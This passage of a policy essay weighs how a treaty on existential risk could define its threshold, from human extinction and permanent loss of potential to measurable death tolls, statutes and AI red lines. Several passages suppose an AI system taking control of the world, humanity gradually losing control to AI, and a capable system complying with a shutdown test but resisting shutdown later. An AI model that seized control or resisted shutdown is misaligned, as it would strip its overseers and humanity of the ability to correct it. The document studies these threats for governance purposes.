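A supporter of the strict threshold can reply that nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases already have their own treaties, so a new one could concentrate on unregulated dangers. This argument is reasonable for climate change, where nearly every state has joined the existing agreements, but less persuasive for nuclear weapons, because no state that has them has joined the treaty banning them.

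Another objection is that the only conclusive proof that a hazard can kill everyone is that it has done so, and by then it is too late to act. McKinnon answers with a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which people should act without waiting for a precise probability if the possible loss is massive, the cost of prevention is not excessive, and the loss is likely enough to take seriously. Shue considers a loss likely enough when scientists understand well how it would happen and the conditions for it are accumulating.

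Shue's test is less useful for catastrophes involving AI, nanotechnology or synthetic biology than for global warming or nuclear winter, because the evidence and theory are much weaker, according to McKinnon. A new treaty would be most likely to address those three technologies.

The hardest objection concerns a war that kills 99% of people. At today's population, about 80 million would survive, which is 16,000 times the tournament's limit. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that killed 99% of humanity and a war that killed everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because extinction would also prevent all the lives and achievements that could have come later.

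Parfit's argument would justify a sharp legal line at extinction, but it relies on the value of future generations, which makes the threshold less neutral. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes the rival view, that extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills. On that view, extinction is not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, and a treaty has little reason to treat the two differently. Supporters of the threshold therefore can't easily call it neutral while also arguing that the loss of the last 1% of people matters most.

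### Events that begin a path to extinction

A war that killed 99% of people might still lead to extinction if the survivors then failed to recover. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a way to include such cases by dividing extinction into three phases. In the first, *origin*, prevention fails and something starts to cause harm. In the second, *scaling*, the response fails and the harm becomes a global catastrophe. In the third, *endgame*, humanity proves insufficiently resilient, and the catastrophe either reaches everyone or leaves the survivors unable to last. The probability of extinction from a given hazard is then

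p = c × g × e

where *c* is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose a type of war has a 10% chance of starting this century, a 50% chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it starts, and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it becomes one. The overall probability of extinction from such a war is 0.1%. Halving any of the three probabilities halves this risk, so cutting the chance of war from 10% to 5% reduces it as much as cutting the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction from 2% to 1%. The last column of the table above gives a rough estimate of *e*, which suggests that nuclear war is a smaller extinction risk than AI mainly because more people would probably survive it.

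Treaties are most useful in the first phase, when governments can still stop a weapon from being built or a pathogen from escaping. A drafter could therefore keep extinction as the threshold but cover any event that could begin a process leading to it. Nuclear war would qualify if it could cause a winter long enough to end farming, a danger Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a habitat risk. It could also qualify as a capability risk if civilisation never recovered and the remaining population died, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years later, in a disaster that an advanced society could have prevented.

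But almost anything can begin such a process. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe "risk factors", such as regional wars and bad global governance, which weaken humanity's defences without threatening extinction themselves. If the treaty covered these, its scope would no longer be hard to stretch, which was what made an extinction threshold attractive. A better clause would cover a hazard from the first phase, but only if it had an identifiable route through all three. This matches their advice to concentrate on hazards with a realistic chance of getting past prevention, response and resilience. There would be a good case for including nuclear war, but not an ordinary border war.

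### The proposed crime of postericide

McKinnon proposes a new international crime, postericide, which would make individuals liable for "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

Near extinction can mean that few people are left or that little time is left, but neither is a reliable sign. Our ancestors lived in small numbers for millennia without dying out, whereas a physics accident could kill billions of people at once with no earlier decline. McKinnon therefore looks for an "extinction mechanism", a process that could rapidly reduce the population or kill everyone. A person commits the crime by helping to create such a mechanism or make one worse.

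Postericide does not require anyone to die. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, where the prosecutor need not prove that the driver would have caused a crash. She finds no precedent in international law for a crime of endangerment. By her account, existing international crimes all require intention, whereas hers would include recklessness. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* makes a rival proposal for a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. A leader who recklessly ran a dangerous weapons programme might commit postericide but not omnicide.

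A threshold close to extinction suits criminal law because offences have to be defined in advance. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, judges can convict only for conduct that was already a crime at the time. They must interpret the definition strictly and resolve any ambiguity in the accused's favour. An offence of "reducing humanity's potential" would give a defendant little idea of what was forbidden. McKinnon, who doubts that international criminal law could protect such things as future progress in knowledge, reaches a similar threshold by basing the crime on the harm that near extinction would do to people's security.

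Even so, her definition may be too vague for a criminal court. Legislators can use crash statistics to set an alcohol limit for drivers, but there are no statistics on human extinction. In one of her examples, a US president leaves the Paris Agreement, the agreement then fails and the world warms by 7°C. But the agreement allows states to withdraw, and scientists disagree about whether such warming could cause human extinction. A workable offence would probably have to name the prohibited conduct, such as releasing a specified kind of pathogen, much as the AI drafts prohibit training above a given amount of compute. The risk of extinction would then be the reason for the prohibition, and prosecutors would not have to prove that risk in each case.

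McKinnon does not expect many trials. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, she said that the real value of international criminal law is that it expresses ideals humanity shares. She also recognises that the offence could make matters worse if powerful people hid dangerous work to avoid prosecution. Such secrecy would be a serious problem for a treaty that depends on governments and laboratories reporting accidents.

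### Four hard cases

An asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, is among the clearest candidates for meeting an extinction threshold, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports disagreement about whether some people would survive even that. Ord considers the risk of extinction high for an asteroid of that size, and lower but not negligible for one between one and ten kilometres across. A treaty covering any impact that could cause extinction would include both, while one covering only impacts likely to cause it might include only the larger. Neither treaty would clearly cover a 100-metre asteroid, although one researcher suggests treating that as the size at which an impact could become a global catastrophe.

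A strict test would probably exclude nuclear winter. According to *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, Australia is resilient in the widest range of scenarios, but nowhere is resilient in all of them. People who survived the winter might therefore be badly placed to survive a pandemic that followed. A clause covering the start of a path to extinction could include nuclear winter, but a nuclear-armed state could reasonably argue that the path was too speculative, so parties that want to include nuclear war should name it explicitly.

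To cause extinction, an engineered pandemic would have to reach submarine crews and isolated islanders as well as cities, so the pathogen would probably have to spread for a long time before anyone noticed. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1 in 10,000 by 2100. Ord's figure for the next hundred years is 1 in 30, but he was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes short of extinction. "Mirror bacteria" are a stronger candidate for an extinction risk. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and the scientists who warned against them in 2024 thought they could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. That would allow them to attack the food supply as well as people.

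**Survivors without power.** Suppose that an AI system takes control of the world and keeps a million people alive, healthy and able to have children, but lets them decide nothing about their future. Humanity would not be extinct, or even near extinction on McKinnon's test, because no mechanism would be reducing the population. The 5,000 rule would class a group of 4,000 captives as extinct and a group of 6,000 as survivors, although both would be equally powerless. The treaty could cover the groups of 6,000 and a million only if their captivity was likely to end in extinction, for instance because they could no longer adapt to new dangers. If the AI looked after them well, the treaty would not apply.

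## Permanent loss of humanity's potential as the threshold

A threshold of permanently lost potential, unlike an extinction threshold, would cover an AI that kept a million people healthy but powerless. Greaves notes in her survey of the definitions that most of the academic literature defines existential risk in roughly this way. The researchers who developed the idea mainly wanted to work out which dangers deserve the most attention. A vague boundary does little harm for that purpose, but in a treaty the same wording would determine whether a government had broken the law.

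### Where the wider definition comes from

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk "terminal" if it would kill its victims or permanently cripple them. For one person, that could mean death or a life sentence, which leaves the prisoner alive but with little chance of the life he wanted. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. It would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade because humanity could eventually recover from both.

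Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the standard of value explicit. The potential at stake became potential "for desirable future development", and he divided existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction, if it comes before technological maturity. This is his term for economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, collapse again and again, or level off.
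- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. One example is a rich civilisation of machines that feel nothing.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts the outcomes by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value, which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes his explanation that the destruction need not be total, so some remote chance of recovery may remain. Ord deliberately leaves the thresholds vague.

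### How to measure the loss

Greaves shows that "loss of potential" has several meanings, and the same event can count as a loss under one but not another. One of her cases is a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose that humanity was on course for a future worth 100 and that immediate, painless extinction is worth 0. Under the dictatorship, the future is worth 5 if the regime lasts and, ignoring the years of misrule, 100 if it falls.

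| Measure | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value, if the regime lasts | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Actual value, if the regime falls | 100 | 100 | None |
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | None |
| Expected value | 100 | 5.95 | 94% |

The first two rows measure the loss after the fact, so nobody can know on the day of the takeover whether it is an existential catastrophe. That depends on how long the regime lasts. A treaty about risks could still use this measure, because a 99% chance of losing 95% of the future's value is an enormous risk, whatever happens later.

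In the third row, potential means the best future that remains possible. Greaves rejects this reading because even a slim chance of escape would preserve humanity's potential in full. She adds that, strictly speaking, nothing may ever become impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 99% chance of one worth 5 give an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

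"A large fraction" needs a figure too. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If the dictatorship had a 20% chance of falling, the expected value after the takeover would be 24, a loss of 76%, which would be a catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. If that chance later disappeared, the expected value would drop from 24 to 5, a second catastrophe under the 50% threshold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that one regime can cause two catastrophes in this way. A treaty would have to specify whether the parties' duties started again after the second.

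Expected value also depends on which probabilities the parties use. Greaves considers two kinds. Probabilities based on an observer's evidence vary with the observer, and objective chances are hard to specify. Two governments with different intelligence reports could both apply the test correctly and reach different answers.

She also imagines a regime that has secretly used advanced AI to make itself permanent. If its subjects think they have a 30% chance of overthrowing it, they will put the expected value of the future at 33.5, then lower it to 5 when they learn that they can't. Under a carelessly worded definition, the discovery itself would be an existential catastrophe, and an inspector who published the evidence would have caused it. Greaves would prefer to count only the loss that an event causes, not what people learn from it.

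### The words a drafter would have to define

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that what we should value stops at the boundary of a biological species. He suggests that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature could be an existential catastrophe. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine already forbids deliberate changes to the genome that a person's descendants would inherit. If every state adopted that rule and nobody could repeal it, Bostrom's definition might count the result as an existential catastrophe, though many governments would call it a victory for human rights. A treaty would avoid this problem if it referred to human beings and defined them by birth and descent.

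Defining "potential" requires a standard of what is worth achieving. Bostrom considers his first two classes descriptive, because they refer only to technological maturity, but he accepts that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. That judgement can change what counts as an existential risk. Many people alive today would like to live to see an advanced civilisation. In his 2002 article, Bostrom writes that if "desirable" gives their wishes special weight, even a smooth transition to such a civilisation eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would die before it arrived.

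Whether a loss of potential is "drastic" depends on the baseline. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for a billion years. If humans settled the reachable universe, he estimates at least 10³⁴ years of human life, or about 10³² lives of a hundred years each. A billion happy years spent only on Earth would realise one part in 10¹⁶ of that potential, which would be a drastic loss by that measure but a great success compared with the present. The drafter could make the present the baseline, so that the treaty covered falls from today's position but not the failure to rise above it.

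"Permanent" is the hardest of the four because it requires evidence about the far future. Treaty negotiators have struggled to define even much weaker words. The 1976 Environmental Modification Convention prohibits the hostile use of techniques, such as weather control, that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another party. Its negotiators recorded an understanding that, for that convention only, "long-lasting" meant a period of months, or about a season.

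A year later, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which governs international armed conflicts, prohibited methods of warfare that may be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The protocol does not define "long-term", but the drafting records show that delegates understood it to mean decades, and some mentioned 20 or 30 years as a minimum. The effects of an attack that destroyed a forest for ten years would therefore be long-lasting under the 1976 convention but probably not long-term under the 1977 protocol. The protocol also requires the damage to meet all three conditions, whereas the convention requires only one.

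The two terms were agreed within a year of each other and are nearly synonymous, but the periods they describe differ about a hundredfold. A separate note defines one term, while readers have to search the conference records for the meaning of the other. Both periods are at least short enough for scientists to study. A drafter could replace "permanent" with a fixed period, such as a century, but the definition would then include some disasters from which humanity would eventually recover.

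### Why cover more than extinction

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example in which an extinction threshold identifies the wrong event. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under a definition based on extinction, the catastrophe is the eruption. A treaty that tried to prevent only extinction would therefore concentrate on volcanoes, even though most of the damage happened when the regime took power.

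The wider threshold may also appeal to people who do not think extinction would be especially bad. Greaves expects many of them to regard a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom finds further support outside utilitarianism, including a duty to pass on what earlier generations achieved.

The most topical reason for using lost potential as the threshold is that humanity could lose control to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent human disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction and irreversible collapse. In this outcome, humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, though people might remain alive and prosperous. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* groups permanent disempowerment with extinction as a catastrophe to survive, and treats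 the quality of the future if humanity survives as a different problem. This division is useful to drafters because states could agree to prevent disempowerment without agreeing on what a good future would contain.

### Whose potential?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the usual definitions contain a particular moral outlook, which it calls techno-utopian. Cremer and Kemp trace this outlook to three beliefs: that humans should explore posthuman ways of living, that the best world has the greatest total well-being, and that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction through nuclear war.

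To show that few people share this outlook, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men. Neither survey measured what the world's population thinks about humanity's potential, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct. Even if it is, a diplomat would still need the consent of governments that reject it.

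Ord leaves open what humanity's potential is, which makes his definition appear more neutral than Bostrom's. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to work out its goals. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe from losing its potential without knowing what that potential is. They also argue that an abstract definition can hide values that Bostrom at least states openly. A treaty that used Ord's definition would commit its parties to protecting something they would not define until later, and their choices in the meantime would favour some futures over others.

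Cremer and Kemp add that the definitions set no minimum for the severity of the destruction, the likelihood that it is permanent, or the probability of the whole event. Two competent assessors could therefore study the same hazard and disagree about whether it qualifies. The term also confuses readers. Journalists, for example, have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a 1 in 6 chance of extinction.

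If a treaty used this definition, governments could also turn it against one another's political systems. Bostrom's 2002 examples of threats to humanity's potential include a world government run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement, and a small group that takes over the world by controlling the first superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on dystopias suggests that North Korea is arguably a real example of an enforced dystopia. If a one-party state sold surveillance systems to dozens of countries, a democratic rival could cite this literature to accuse it of preparing a permanent tyranny. The one-party state could cite the same literature to accuse the rival of letting a few AI companies take control of humanity's future.

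The requirement that the loss be worldwide and permanent weakens both accusations, since most repressive governments threaten neither the whole world nor all future generations. But a government making the charge would need only a plausible story about how the accused government could expand. An extinction threshold would make the charge much harder to support. The dispute would be more dangerous if a finding of existential risk triggered emergency powers under the treaty.

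### The forecasters' substitute

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find satisfactory criteria for Ord's definition, which it needed for a study of disagreements about AI. Rosenberg explains that it gave up on the definition after a few interviews and discussions with experts. Its researchers had even more trouble with the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" than with the "unrecoverable dystopia".

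The agreed definition covered extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. One test for such a collapse was a world population below 1 million, and the other was annual world economic output below $1 trillion at 2022 prices. Under either test, the condition had to last at least a million years without a break.

World output was about 100 trillion dollars in 2022, so the economic test requires a fall of roughly 99%, to about 1 trillion dollars. Survivors could meet this test while living fairly well. Fifty million people producing 15,000 dollars each would have a total output of 750 billion dollars a year, and if they stayed at that level, their situation would count as an unrecoverable collapse. A tyranny over 8 billion people with today's economy would not count as an unrecoverable collapse.

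The substitute therefore left out dystopia, and covering dystopia had been one of the main reasons for a wider threshold. One commenter thought the substitute would cover only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover, since he saw no reason for the economy to collapse. One suggestion in the same discussion was to count AI control only if nobody had intended the AIs as humanity's successors, or if the people who appointed them would later have judged that the AIs had turned out badly. Its proposer acknowledged that this was complex, and a court would struggle to establish what those people would have thought.

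A Forecasting Research Institute study brought together 22 forecasters and experts. Even with a numerical definition of existential catastrophe, the group concerned about AI risk put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The institute's difficulty doesn't prove that lawyers would fail. Forecasters need a question whose answer someone can eventually check, whereas treaties often use words such as "significant" and leave courts and later practice to define them. But judges develop the meaning of "significant harm" by comparing cases, such as one polluted river with another, and there are no past cases of humanity permanently losing its potential.

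### Irreversible harm as a narrower test

"Irreversible" is a more familiar word in law than "potential". The 1992 UN climate convention refers to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the human rights treaties of the Americas, went much further in an advisory opinion on the climate emergency, published in July 2025. A majority of its judges found an absolute prohibition on human conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the common ecosystem that makes life possible. They placed this prohibition in *jus cogens*, the small group of rules that no treaty can override, which includes the bans on genocide and slavery.

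The Court did not need a theory of humanity's potential to reach this result. Its rule protects conditions that nearly any future would require, so people who disagree about which future is best could all accept it. But the opinion is not a judgment against any state, and governments outside the region have no duty to follow it. The rule also covers only damage to the ecosystem. A pathogen that killed people and spared other species might fall outside it, and a political system that nobody could remove would too.

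Irreversibility alone is also not a sufficient threshold. The loss of a single beetle species is irreversible, but few governments would accept emergency inspections to prevent it. The term also needs a timescale, because some damage heals only after centuries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that. A treaty could use the same definition and state the timescale.

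Greaves describes a way to write such a clause by replacing the value-laden words in a definition with a description of the cases that matter most. Drafters could start from the two outcomes short of extinction that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The treaty would cover an event that left people alive but with no realistic way, for at least a stated number of years, to rebuild an organised society or change who or what governed them. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it protects people's ability to choose a future without ranking the futures they might choose. There would still be disputes over what is "realistic", but they would mostly be about evidence.

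Bostrom offers some support for this approach. He argues that people may be wrong about what a good future contains, so they should preserve their ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. He treats this as a complement to his own definition, but rival governments would find a treaty based on it easier to sign.

### Collapse, tyranny, stagnation and gradual loss of control

Suppose a nuclear war destroys industrial civilisation and leaves 50 million people farming by hand. Bostrom's definition covers this only if they never recover, and he thinks one might expect survivors of even a global nuclear war to rebuild eventually. Anyone who claims they could not has to explain why. One possible reason is that industry has already used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, but surviving books and machines would make rebuilding easier. If the treaty said "permanent", a nuclear-armed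 state could deny that it applied. A clause with a period of 100 years would be much harder to evade, because the state's opponents would only have to show that rebuilding would probably take longer than that.

A worldwide tyranny would meet the irreversibility clause if its subjects had no realistic means of removing it. The 1% chance in Greaves's example would hardly count as realistic, but a 20% chance might. A regime that ruled the world would not let anyone enforce the treaty, so the duties would have to apply before such a regime took power. They could restrict tools that might make a government impossible to remove, such as automated surveillance of every citizen or an army of machines with no human soldiers. Naming those tools would give states less opportunity to condemn one another's ideologies, although several powerful governments would object to the list.

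**Chosen stagnation** divides the definitions most sharply. Every country might vote to give up further technological progress and live comfortably at the present level. Bostrom would count this as permanent stagnation if it lasted. Ord would also count an irrevocable renunciation of progress as an existential catastrophe, provided humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at first, but the child loses most of what life could have offered. The analogy holds only if humanity is more like a child than an adult who has decided she has enough.

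Under these definitions, a treaty on existential risk could also conflict with a treaty on AI. A technologically mature civilisation, as Bostrom describes it, could build superintelligent minds. If states banned superintelligence and made the ban impossible to lift, they could cause an existential catastrophe in his sense while trying to prevent one. The irreversibility clause would avoid this conflict for any ban that later generations could repeal, because it would apply only if the people who chose stagnation also took away their descendants' ability to choose differently.

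A gradual loss of control to AI has no single event on which to base a finding. Governments and companies might hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people no longer had the skills or institutions to take them back. If each year's delegation reduced the expected value of the future by 1%, no single year would come near either of Greaves's cut-offs, but about 63% of the value would be gone after a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). One of the definitions she considers compares expected value at two dates instead of depending on a single event. A treaty that used it would have to specify the interval between them.

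Ord dates a slow catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later. People may not notice when they pass that point. For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki identify conditions that inspectors could check beforehand. They argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment as long as humans keep effective decision rights, can replace the systems they rely on, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. A treaty could require governments to show regularly that they can still run essential services without a particular AI system, or with a different one. A government that failed the test would have to restore that ability, without anyone having to prove that its dependence had become permanent.

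## Lower thresholds that can be measured

Nobody would be left to confirm that humanity had died out, and confirming that a loss of potential was permanent would require waiting indefinitely. Drafters therefore often replace both existential thresholds with something observable, such as a number of deaths, a sum of damage, a breakdown in public services or an event that tends to come before a catastrophe. This makes it easier to agree on whether a past event qualified, although preventing the next one would still depend on forecasts.

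### A tenth of humanity

Rhodes and Kemp define a global catastrophic risk as one that "plausibly leads to the loss of 10% or more of global population", or about 800 million people today. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, so the threshold is well above the toll of any modern catastrophe. A demographer could apply it without judging the value of humanity's future.

The wording would need work before it could go into a treaty. About 60 million people die in a normal year, so 800 million die roughly every thirteen years without any catastrophe. A drafter would have to count only deaths above the expected number and set a period, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked about 10% of humanity dying within five years. "Loss" is ambiguous too. If birth rates stayed low for long enough, the population could fall by a tenth without any unusual deaths,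 and few governments would want a treaty on catastrophes to cover family size. The drafter should also specify whether deaths from a famine count towards the total for the war that caused it, because famine might cause most of the deaths after a nuclear war.

For existential risk, Rhodes and Kemp use a curtailment threshold, the "drastic and permanent curtailment of societal progress". They add that a global collapse could serve as its lower bound, because nobody knows how a collapse would unfold in a world with weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the fall of the western Roman Empire, a collapse of governments everywhere today would leave behind about 12,000 nuclear warheads and many collections of dangerous pathogens, and fighting over these could turn a recoverable collapse into a permanent one. A treaty that adopted this lower bound would not require proof that the survivors could never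 rebuild.

The argument is reasonable as a precaution, though the same uncertainty allows for a quick recovery. "Collapse" also needs a measure, and a death toll is a poor one. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet most of the continent's kingdoms survived. But a worldwide failure of electricity grids might bring down governments before a tenth of humanity had died. A drafter could instead use a fall in world food or electricity production, which agencies already track.

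### Two definitions in a US statute

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, sets two thresholds. The higher one, for existential risk, is human extinction. The lower one, for global catastrophic risk, is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. Congress gave no number of deaths for either. An earlier Senate bill, summarised in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), also mentioned events that would "destroy" civilisation. Omitting that word from the final text probably changes nothing, because an event that destroys civilisation also harms it.

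The Act has a third definition, for "global catastrophic and existential threats", with an even lower threshold. A threat qualifies if it could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and US law uses "critical infrastructure" to mean systems vital to the United States. On a literal reading, a blackout confined to the United States could therefore count as a global catastrophic threat.

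The definition gives six examples: nuclear war, the worst pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, "sudden and severe changes to the climate", and threats from emerging technologies, whether deliberate or accidental. The last category is open-ended, so it can cover a technology that nobody had thought of in 2022. The examples don't include gradual warming, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

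Congress could use loose definitions because the Act mainly requires officials to study and plan. Every ten years, the Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress an assessment with expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, giving likelihood and consequences separately. The assessment must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and list possible threats, however unlikely. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate these assessments and reports. If officials misjudge what would "set back" civilisation, the assessment will contain an unnecessary chapter, but the same mistake under a treaty with inspections or sanctions could cause a diplomatic crisis.

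The first assessment was due in December 2023 but was published about ten months late, around the end of October 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). The research organisation RAND (2024) carried it out and examined six threats and hazards. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. Its chapter on artificial intelligence considers the disempowerment of humanity as well as war and pandemics. Disempowerment without extinction falls outside the Act's definition of existential risk, but it could well "set back human civilization" and so meet the vaguer definition of global catastrophic risk.

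### The UN's disaster treaty

Governments are about to negotiate a low threshold of their own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, prepared the text from which they will start. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) define a disaster as "a calamitous event or series of events" that results in at least one of four outcomes:

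- widespread loss of life
- great human suffering and distress
- mass displacement
- large-scale material or environmental damage

The outcome must also seriously disrupt the functioning of society, so large-scale damage that left society working normally would not qualify. A powerful earthquake in the middle of the ocean would fail the first test if it harmed nobody.

The Commission deliberately set no figures, to leave governments some discretion. (The UN's phrase "complex global shock" has no numerical threshold either.) A disaster need not cross a border. It can be natural or human-made, and as slow as a drought or a rise in sea level. Several small floods can qualify together even if none would alone.

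Two of the Commission's choices would be useful in an existential risk treaty. First, it defined a disaster as the event that disrupts society. The 1998 Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications treats the disruption itself as the disaster, but the Commission thought a legal text needed a more precise definition. Second, it decided that an event that could disrupt society still counts as a disaster if good preparation prevents the disruption. Without a similar rule, an existential risk treaty might stop covering a hazard once the treaty's measures began to work.

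China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* point out that the definition of disaster determines the scope of the whole treaty but does not specify who decides whether society has been seriously disrupted, or how. The Commission intended the wording to exclude political and economic crises, but China doubts that it does. The United Kingdom proposes adding that neither an armed conflict nor a political or economic crisis is "in itself" a disaster. It has also put the definition in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not yet accepted.

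China would go further and exclude both armed conflict and "situations related to armed conflict". Under the British wording, a nuclear war would not be a disaster, but a worldwide famine that followed it could be. The Chinese wording might exclude the famine as well. China notes that the United States, Russia and India have also supported leaving armed conflict out. The exclusion makes sense in a treaty on disaster relief, because the law of armed conflict already covers relief in wartime. But an existential risk treaty that borrowed the definition could exclude nuclear war.

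The Commission took up the subject in 2007 and recommended a treaty in 2016. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly decided in December 2024 to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2027. The United Nations lists 45 submissions that governments and the European Union made before the preparatory committee met from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United States and an alliance of small island states sent theirs afterwards. The General Assembly's legal committee discussed the treaty on 13 and 14 October. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* timetable, the negotiating conference will run in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if the delegates need them.

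If the conference succeeds, states may have some duties to prevent the worst catastrophes without a definition of existential risk. Draft article 9 would require each state to reduce the risk of disasters, including by passing laws to prevent them. The United Kingdom wants the text to limit this duty to territory that a state controls. A government would then have to take precautions at its own pathogen laboratories, but the article would give it no right to inspect a neighbour's. An existential risk treaty could add that right, but it would need a higher threshold to justify it.

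### Loss of control as an early threshold

A drafter who wants to act before anyone dies can set the threshold at a precursor, an earlier event that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. It warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and that people would find it harder to keep "meaningful human control", but it did not mention extinction.

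The organisers hesitated over that word, then left it out because they believed it would have stopped most heads of state and organisations from signing. They described a loss of meaningful human control as the precursor to most worst-case scenarios, including extinction. Advisers and early signatories had also told them that policymakers and the public would find loss of control more concrete. This is useful evidence of what prominent people will sign, although signing a letter commits a government to far less than joining a treaty.

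One critic argued that the letter had won support by being vague. The critic said a red line should be an identifiable threshold that leads to drastic action when crossed, but the examples published with the letter had no clear trigger, and AI had arguably crossed some of them already. An organiser replied that the exact wording had to come from negotiations, and that including a specific line would probably have made the project fail. The organiser also pointed to aviation and nuclear power, where a limit such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year may be arbitrary but still lets people know when to act. This comparison is a reason to set a number, but the letter doesn't set one. Its phrase "meaningful human control" leaves the definition to be argued over later, much as "humanity's potential" does.

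Some of the examples come closer to a test that inspectors could run. One would prohibit AI systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of them. An inspector could order a shutdown to test this, although a capable system might shut down during the test and resist shutdown later. Another possible threshold, from OpenAI's safety framework, is met if AI speeds up research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Inspectors could check most of this from a company's records, but they would need to agree on what counts as a generation.

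Each hazard needs its own early threshold. The threshold for asteroids could be size, which astronomers can estimate long before an impact. Rhodes and Kemp report that an object more than one kilometre across could cool the whole planet, and that one between 140 metres and a kilometre could cause a global catastrophe indirectly. The threshold for a new virus could be sustained spread between people. A treaty that relied on such thresholds would be easier to apply, but it would cover only the hazards for which its drafters had found a threshold.

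### Fifty people or a billion dollars

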